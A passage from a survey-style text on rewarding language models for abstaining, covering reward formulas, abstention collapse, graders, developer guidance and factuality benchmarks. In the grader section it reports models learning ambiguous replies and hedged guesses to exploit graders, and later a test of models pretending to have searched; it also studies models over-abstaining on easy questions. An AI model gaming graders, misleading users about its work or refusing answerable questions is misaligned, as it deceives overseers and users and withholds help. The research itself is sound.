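In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the three-level reward on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The main measure, truthfulness, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

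These are the averages for Llama over the four question sets.

| Training | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Truthfulness, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Truthfulness, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | −26.7 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 4.5 |
| Three-level reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

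The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost no abstentions. With the three-level reward, Llama gave far fewer wrong answers, and when given documents it also gave more right answers than before training. On CRAG with documents, Llama's errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its truthfulness rose from 5.3 to 37.2. Qwen's errors fell by a similar amount, but its accuracy when answering from memory also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

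Most of the abstentions were appropriate. Of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the trained Llama model abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of these questions wrongly.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstention the full reward of 1 on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This helped when added to the right-or-wrong reward, but it lowered average truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2 when added to the three-level reward. They attribute the drop to labels that went out of date as the model learned. Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of ranked pairs scored much lower, at −10.1. Rebuilding the pairs after each round of training raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

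### Changing the reward for abstention

If abstaining earns r instead of 0, the threshold moves. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. The model should answer when this exceeds r, which means when

p > (r + 1)/2

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two models with different values of r on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know". The table gives percentages of replies and the threshold that the formula implies.

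| r | Implied threshold | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen 4B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 | 6 | 78 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

When r was −0.5, neither model abstained, as the formula predicts. The threshold at that value is 25%, and the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model should never abstain. Qwen gradually abstained more as r rose. At r = 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, well above the threshold for that reward.

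Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right. The jump may have happened because its confidence varied little between questions, which would have put most of them below the new threshold at once.

Qwen seems to have abstained too little when trained at r = 0. That setting is meant to train it for a penalty of 1, but with that penalty it scored 28.7 per 100 questions, while the version trained at r = 0.3 scored 37.7. The test had only about 100 questions, so the nine-point gap could be chance.

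The formula worked less well on MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of these before reinforcement learning, so its groups contained almost no abstentions to reinforce, and after training with r = −0.25 it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on examples that included "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. With this preparation, reinforcement learning produced 44% abstention at r = −0.5 and 96% at r = 0. On the medical questions, abstention after the same preparation and reinforcement learning stayed between 4% and 8% for every r from −0.5 to 0.1. Raising r increased abstention on MATH, as expected, but the amount of abstention depended heavily on how the model behaved before reinforcement learning.

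Wei and colleagues made the same comparison with Llama on CRAG. The last two columns show scores per 100 questions, calculated from their percentages.

| r | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

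They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance. This conclusion depends partly on their measure, which subtracts 1 point for each error and so favours a model trained for a 50% threshold. For users who lose 3 points per error, the model trained with r = 0.5 is the best of the three and the only one that does better than always abstaining.

### Abstention collapse

The same reward can lead a model to decline almost every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. When they updated the model after every 64 questions instead of 128 or 256, it soon abstained on every question. Every reply in a group then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and the reward could no longer change the model.

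The group with one abstention and three errors shows the cause they identify. When they sorted the groups that affect abstention by outcome, the most common kind had errors and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstention has a positive advantage in every such group, so early in training these groups push the model towards abstaining before it has had much chance to find and reinforce correct answers.

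This explains why training pushes a model to abstain on hard questions, but the model should still be able to answer easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied how abstention spreads to easy questions. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia on which answering everything would lose points, and tracked 500 of the easy questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering these fell from 100% to below 1%, although it still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer.

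When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. Rewards on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to decline the easy ones. According to their mathematical analysis, this would not happen to a model that made a separate decision for each question, but a language model uses the same parameters for all questions.

Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty, which could pull the model back towards answering, weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, which makes both roughly 25 times weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. The smaller model had not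 recovered when training ended.

Their analysis also shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can replace the intended threshold. When a model rarely answers, most groups contain at most one answer. In a group of four, a lone correct answer among abstentions has an advantage of 1.73 and a lone error has −1.73, regardless of the penalty for errors. Training then favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to set a threshold of 90%.

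TruthRL used a penalty of 1, for which 50% is the intended threshold, so this distortion did no harm there. Che and colleagues add that retrieved documents may have made answering everything gain points on average, in which case their theory predicts no collapse. But the Llama model trained to answer from memory did not collapse either. It answered 55% of the CRAG questions, even though the version that always answered got only 42.8% right and so lost points on average. Their theory requires such a loss for collapse, but evidently the loss is not enough to cause collapse in practice.

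### Adjusting the reward to what the model can do

KARL, the method the paper is named after, sets rewards according to the group of eight replies to each question. If at least one reply is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge boundary, and a correct answer earns 1 while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If no reply is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. KARL estimates the boundary from the model's current replies, so the estimate changes as the model learns.

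Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use KARL's reward and half use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the plain reward, groups without a correct answer give no training signal, which slows the model's shift towards abstention. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question and trains the model to abstain where it keeps making errors. When the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because its groups no longer contained any abstentions to reward.

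KARL's reward implies a threshold below 50%. Suppose the other seven replies in a group all attempt an answer, each with probability q of being right. Abstaining earns 1 only if all seven fail, so answering has the higher expected reward when q is greater than (1 − q)⁷, or above about 20%. A penalty of 0.25 per error would give the same threshold, so KARL should answer more questions than a model trained on 1, 0 and −1, and make more mistakes.

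The results on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not used in training, support this. The scores per 100 questions come from the percentages that Gao and colleagues report.

| Model and questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| | Three-level reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
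| | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | None | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| | Three-level reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 | −46.3 |
| Llama, BioASQ | None | 55.8 | 43.9 | 0.3 | 11.9 | −75.9 |
| | Three-level reward | 39.0 | 4.0 | 57.0 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
| | KARL | 57.7 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 29.2 |

KARL gave more right answers than the three-level reward in all three comparisons. On BioASQ it also scored higher at both penalties, so the three-level model had been too cautious there. On Natural Questions with Qwen, the three-level model scored higher at both penalties. KARL gave 14.4 more right answers per 100 questions but also 19.1 more wrong ones, which is a net loss if an error counts as much as a correct answer. The three-level model declined 83% of the questions, and Qwen was weak enough on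 them that this was the better policy.

KARL nevertheless has the highest reliability score here, and in seven of Gao and colleagues' eight comparisons overall. This score, which Gao and colleagues take from Xu and colleagues, counts further refusals against a model once it declines more than half of the questions.

Two related methods also adapt the reward. Pan and colleagues give a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the estimated chance of answering correctly. The average reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is still better exactly when p is below 50%. The change doubles the difference in average reward between answering and abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information. Its reward for abstaining is 1 minus the estimated chance of success, minus a penalty calculated over the whole batch of questions to prevent collapse.

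### Training one model for many thresholds

A fixed reward trains a model for only one confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow a threshold t stated in the prompt, using the penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed; their model hallucinated about equally often at every threshold.

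He and colleagues trace that failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most groups lacked at least one of the three outcomes, and in those groups the division removed the only difference between a threshold of 50% and one of 90%. They dropped the division, but penalties at high thresholds were then large enough to dominate training, so they gradually shrank all the rewards at those thresholds during training. At 90%, rewards of 1, 0 and −9 end up as 0.1, 0 and −0.9, which imply the same threshold.

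Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%. Between those thresholds, the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. A model trained with TruthRL's fixed reward hardly changed its behaviour between thresholds. When the researchers put the division back into their own method, the differences between thresholds disappeared.

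The new model responded to the threshold but did not always meet it. A larger version with 30 billion parameters fell short of the requested accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average when all the questions were pooled. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests obscure facts, it fell short by 37 points. It could answer only 8% of those questions correctly, and it still attempted too many of them.

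Che and colleagues instead recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The threshold for abstaining applies only when someone uses the model. The reward combines a point-based bonus for correct answers with a proper scoring rule for the confidence report. Since the model never abstains during training, it cannot learn to abstain out of habit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 98% coverage with 94% accuracy.

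### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A reward can also encourage a model to explain why it cannot answer a flawed question. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that defines x but asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that declines to answer and asks about x instead of y has abstained correctly but has not helped the user fix the question.

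The reward depends on whether the question has an answer. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns 0.3, correctly identifying what is missing earns another 0.7, and failing to abstain earns 0. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns −1. Correct formatting earns an additional point on both kinds of question.

This reverses the order of the two lower levels on answerable questions, where an error scores higher than an abstention. The reward therefore trains a model to recognise flawed questions and to guess on all others, even when it does not know the answer. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and suspects that the question is flawed. Abstaining earns a higher reward on average once the question is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable if the model can say what is missing, or more than 77% likely if it can only say "I don't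 know".

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on a set of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On their own test, the results were as follows.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and said what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
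| Trained on answerable questions only | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Without the reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Without the penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 declined more of the unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1 but answered fewer of the answerable ones correctly. It was more accurate than the original model, but about 10 percentage points less accurate than the version trained only on answerable questions. The explanation reward raised the rate of correct explanations by only 5 points. Most of the model's ability to explain came from the worked examples, since a version trained without them explained correctly just 8.5% of the time. The test draws on the same source datasets as the worked examples, but on SelfAware, which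 was new to the model, abstention on unanswerable questions still rose from 82.3% to 91.4%.

### Paying abstention as much as a correct answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used only two reward levels. A language model compares each reply with documents retrieved from the web, and the reply earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts them and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so its reward, r, equals that of a correct answer. The threshold formula then gives 100%, and a model could earn the full reward by always abstaining.

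The KL penalty gives the model the missing reason to answer. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Replies with equal rewards therefore keep their original relative odds.

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is wrong the other 60%. If training removes nearly all the errors, the model will answer correctly about 75% of the time and abstain 25%. If the original model was right only 2% of the time and still abstained 10% of the time, the trained model will abstain about 83% of the time. How often the trained model abstains thus depends on the original model's habits, whereas in other setups it depends on a middle reward level.

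On short factual questions from PopQA and GPQA, Qwen3 8B's average rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen and colleagues forced it to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so training had not erased the facts. When allowed to abstain, it gave fewer correct answers than the original model, a relative drop of less than 15%.

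The method also suits long texts, which can't simply be classed as right, wrong or abstaining. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A different reward, based on the share of supported claims, led to vaguer writing, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward.

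In one comparison, a KL penalty of 0.001 let the model earn its reward with very short, uninformative replies, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any of their general benchmarks, so that rule accounts for part of the preserved ability. These precautions may also explain why this result differs from cases where models collapsed despite a KL penalty. The penalty can hold a model near its original behaviour while it still answers often, but it does little to bring back a model that has nearly stopped answering.

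### Accuracy, new subjects and model size

In nearly all these studies training greatly reduced wrong answers, but the results differed on whether it also reduced correct ones. TruthRL's Llama model gave more correct answers when it had documents to consult, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the same model, trained with the same three rewards, gave fewer. The tasks differed in that Wei and colleagues let the model reason before answering, which can help it use documents or recall a fact, while Gao and colleagues asked for replies of at most 64 tokens from memory, without reasoning. The fair comparison is with a model that received the same training without a reward for abstention. Compared with such a model, one rewarded for abstaining usually gave fewer correct answers, because some uncertain guesses would have been right. An exception in Gao and colleagues' tests was GSM8K, a set of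 school mathematics problems, on which Llama got 85.5% right with the three-level reward and 85.2% with a right-or-wrong one.

Caution learned on one subject can carry over to another where it is less appropriate. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the three-level reward cut Llama's accuracy on a collection of hard reasoning tasks from 64.3% to 53.4%, and the model abstained 28.1% of the time. With KARL, accuracy was 62.5%. TruthRL's training on factual questions, however, did not hurt performance on GSM8K, where right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and wrong ones fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The difficulty of the training questions also affects how often a model abstains. After KARL training on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on only 0.5% of Natural Questions and got 51% wrong.

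The effect of model size is less clear. TruthRL improved truthfulness on CRAG by 25.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 8.5 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 10.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had fewer errors to remove. But the two-level reward removed more errors on short questions from the 8-billion-parameter model than from the 4-billion-parameter one. None of these experiments included a frontier model, so they don't measure how much one would gain.

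### Dependence on automatic graders

A three-level reward depends on accurate grading. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed answer-matching rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered almost none correctly. Such rules tend to mark correct answers wrong when they are worded unexpectedly. If answering rarely earns a point, abstaining yields the highest expected reward, however much the model knows.

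Language-model graders accept more wordings, but models can exploit them in other ways. Gao and colleagues noticed that models learned to write ambiguous replies when a single grader sorted replies into correct, wrong and abstaining. The grader could count an ambiguous reply as correct if it contained the answer and as an abstention if it did not. To prevent this, they first searched for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the remaining replies to the grader.

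That rule also has a loophole. A model trained with the three-level reward was asked what would happen if farmers drove away the local hawks. It replied that the chicken population would probably increase, but that it did not know the exact outcome. The expected answer was that mice and rats would multiply. The reply counted as an abstention, although it made a prediction that a reader might well believe.

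Checking replies against retrieved documents fails in a different case, when the search finds nothing relevant. No document then contradicts the reply, so an invented fact earns the same reward as a true one. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding training prompts with fewer than three documents, but this also removes some of the most obscure subjects, where a model most needs to learn to abstain.

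## What developers ask of deployed models and how the models score

Rewards and benchmark penalties assign a numerical value to "I do not know". Developers also publish documents that guide training and describe how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec (version of 27 October 2025) ranks answers as "confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer", followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a confident wrong one.

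### OpenAI's five outcomes

Removing the two hedged outcomes leaves the three-level ordering. Hedging, as in "I think it's 3 July", reduces the difference in utility between a right and a wrong answer but does not eliminate it.

When a model should hedge depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −1.5 and −3. The expected utilities are as follows.

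| Chance of being right | Confident answer | Hedged answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.60 | −0.18 | 0 |

With these values, the model should abstain when its confidence is below about 68%, hedge between 68% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. Hedging is sometimes the best choice because it halves the loss from an error but reduces the value of a right answer by only 30%. If it reduced both by the same proportion, it would never be the best choice.

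In the Model Spec's examples, the grade also depends on how hard the model tried, which the ranking omits. For a difficult competition geometry problem, OpenAI classes both a confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" as violations. A model has only "minor issues" if it tries two approaches, admits that it failed and offers to continue, or if it gives a wrong answer but points out the assumption it doubts.

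In another example, a user asks what a pill is for and includes a blurry photograph of the bottle. It is a violation for the model to guess ibuprofen or to reply "I can't answer that". OpenAI wants the model to say that it cannot read the label and ask for the name of the medication.

Two further examples concern MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a program computes from text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it and should state it. Adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, and the model should say that it is not sure and recommend a program that computes hashes. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes, so a guess has practically no chance of being right, and abstaining is better if there is any meaningful penalty for wrong answers.

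When a model is unsure of a quantity, OpenAI prefers an approximate answer to a falsely precise one or none at all. If asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, a model may say "over 100" or "100–150", but "127" is a violation because it implies precision the model does not have.

In general, a model should mention uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would or should change what the user does. It should consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause, which correspond to p and k in the threshold formula. It should also weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user.

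By default, OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty in words instead of percentages. They should say "I don't know" when they have no leading guess and "I think" when they have one that could well be wrong. Words are easier to read, but users who want to compare a model's confidence with their own threshold have to ask for a number.

OpenAI calls the section on uncertainty a "guideline", meaning a default that context can override. Someone playing a quiz can therefore ask for a best guess and get one.

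On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

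### Anthropic's constitution and the gap between guidance and behaviour

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, acknowledging what it does not know and sounding neither more nor less sure than it is. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It may explicitly decline to answer, but it should generally avoid deliberate vagueness, including answers too vague to be wrong.

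Anthropic's constitution has no ranking like OpenAI's. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character. The difference may be small in practice for abstention. Anthropic treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback, so its guidance also places abstaining between a right answer and a false one, and neither company states how confident a model should be before it answers.

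Written guidance is also an aim that deployed models do not always meet. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Model Spec that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' guidance and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those tests covered many kinds of behaviour, so they are weak evidence about how models handle uncertainty, which factual benchmarks measure more directly.

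### SimpleQA and its F-score

OpenAI introduced the SimpleQA benchmark in 2024, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so the scores are lower than models' accuracy in everyday use.

Besides accuracy, OpenAI proposed an F-score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, the score simplifies to

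F = 2c / (1 + a)

Attempting one more question raises the F-score's denominator, but raises the numerator only if the answer is right. The attempt improves the score on average if its chance of being right is above F/2, where F is the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.38 should therefore answer whenever it is more than 19% sure, as it would if a right answer earned 1 point and an error lost about 0.23. This threshold rises with the model's score but never exceeds 50%.

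In the original tests, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 0.38 to 0.35. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Claude would have ranked higher, scoring −7.2 per 100 questions to GPT-4o's −22.6.

The F-score is still an improvement on accuracy. Among OpenAI's models, o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks higher when errors carry a small penalty, and it also has the higher F-score, 0.30 to 0.24.

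Some of the dataset's reference answers were wrong, and some topics appeared too often. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) corrected these problems in *SimpleQA Verified*, a smaller set of 1,000 questions. It keeps the three grades and the F-score, so it also keeps the low threshold.

### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark in November 2025 that does penalise errors. AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Its main score is

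net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partial answers count as zero. This is the three-level score with a penalty of 1.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at the launch. A program that answered "I do not know" to every question would have scored at least as high as the other 36. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly than the other models.

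Scores have risen a great deal since. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its maximum setting. The comparison with 2025 understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorisation of test questions does not seem to explain the gains. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and when it introduced the new version in October, the average gap between public and private scores across 86 models was only 0.2 points.

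The difference between Fable's two figures implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% on which it abstains or gives a partial answer. More computation raised accuracy slightly without increasing the share of wrong answers. At two lower settings, accuracy was 77% and 78%, and the figures implied about 13% wrong answers in each case.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct. For Fable this is roughly 12/21, or 57%, so when it does not give a fully correct answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Fable leads because of how many questions it answers correctly, and it is far from the most cautious model on the list.

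The hallucination rate can mislead when read alone. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, but one gets 80 right and the other 20. The more knowledgeable model has a hallucination rate of 50%, and the other 12.5%. A model that never answers has a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis reported in mid-2026 that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%.

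The most accurate model has tended not to be the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In December, Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, at its medium setting.

### Fable and Carbon under different penalties

Which of the two current leaders, Fable or Carbon, is better depends on the penalty for an error. Fable's three settings have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Since Carbon's hallucination rate is 4%, its accuracy is at most about 65%. The table compares Fable with Carbon at three possible levels of accuracy below that limit, with scores per 100 questions.

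| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | Score, k = 9 | Carbon overtakes Fable at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% accurate | 60 | 1.6 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 45.6 | k = 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 50% accurate | 50 | 2 | 48 | 44 | 32 | k = 2.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 40% accurate | 40 | 2.4 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 18.4 | k = 4.1 |

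With a penalty of 1, Fable is better in every row. With a penalty of 3, Carbon is better if its accuracy is above about 49%. With a penalty of 9, Fable scores worse than a model that always abstains, and Carbon is better if its accuracy is above only about 5%.

Fable is therefore the better choice for someone drafting quiz questions, since it supplies many more right answers and they can check the doubtful ones. Someone looking up dosages without time to check them might do better with Carbon. These figures describe default behaviour, and Fable might decline more often if its instructions stated a heavy penalty for wrong answers, as the proposal for confidence targets recommends.

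### How people respond to expressions of doubt

The utility of a hedged answer depends on what people do with it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included a first-person expression of doubt, such as the one in the title, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

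The impersonal phrase "It's not clear, but..." had effects similar to those of first-person phrases, but they were weaker and not statistically significant. OpenAI recommends phrases of the more effective, first-person kind, such as "I think" and "I'm not sure".

Hedging is the middle option between answering plainly and abstaining. A hedge makes people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The rise in accuracy shows that it did in this experiment. Participants benefited from trusting the system less because it was often wrong.

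People do not apply that scepticism unprompted. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model's answers both when the answers expressed certainty and when they included no comment on their reliability. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought people's judgements closer to the answers' actual accuracy.

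Zhou and colleagues also examined the human ratings that developers use to train reward models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Training on these ratings may teach a model to hide doubts that would have helped its users.

These experiments mostly tested hedged answers, which still give people an answer to accept or reject. A bare "I do not know" cannot mislead anyone about the answer, but users may switch to a competitor that guesses. Single sessions with paid participants are a poor way to measure this switching, because the participants cannot take their questions elsewhere.

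### What search leaves for abstention

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test what a model can recall, but many deployed chatbots can search the web. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o from memory. The smaller GPT-4o mini went from about 9% to 88%, so the gap between the two models nearly disappeared with search.

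Search adds a fourth option to answering, hedging and abstaining, and it can raise the confidence a system needs to answer from memory. Suppose that a search finds the right answer 90% of the time, that the system abstains when it finds nothing, and that the delay reduces the user's utility by 0.05. Searching is worth 0.85, which is better than abstaining immediately. With a penalty of 3 for errors, answering from memory is worth 4p − 3, where p is the probability of being right, so the system should skip the search only if it is more than 96% sure, compared with a threshold of 75% without search.

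Abstention is still valuable in this example, but the system abstains after searching instead of before. If it gave a wrong answer each time the search failed, searching would be worth only 0.55 per question. Being able to say "I searched and did not find it" therefore adds 0.3 per question, even though the system says it on only one question in ten.

Models may be less likely to abstain after a search than before one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models with documents that did not contain enough information to answer a question. Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The documents were relevant enough to suggest an answer, and the model abstained less often. Larger models of the time also tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient.

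Search can also return sources that disagree. In OpenAI's example of good practice, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the preferred reply, the model searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, based on United Nations data. OpenAI rejects a reply that gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as probably out of date. The first figure is 14% higher, and a population rarely grows that much in under three years, so the sources probably differ in method as well as date. A careful answer would give both figures or say "between 6 and 7 million".

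Users sometimes ask about facts that are not public, such as why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI suggests that the model describe what has been reported, label any further reasons as possibilities, and add that neither company has confirmed them. Stating one motive as fact is a violation, and so is replying that everything is speculation, because that withholds what the model found in its search.

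Finally, the search tool may fail. A model that gets no results can report the failure, or it can answer from memory and let the user believe it searched. Even a correct answer from memory is then misleading, because the user thinks the model checked it. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) includes a test with a broken search tool, listed alongside tests of whether the models deceive users.

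## Conservative policies for systems that act

A chatbot that says "I do not know" leaves the world as it was. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools or machinery, has three similar options when it is unsure: it can do nothing, keep to a default that people already trust, or ask a person. Each is meant to be worse than the right action and better than a wrong one, just as abstaining falls between a right and a wrong answer, but whether this holds depends on the situation.

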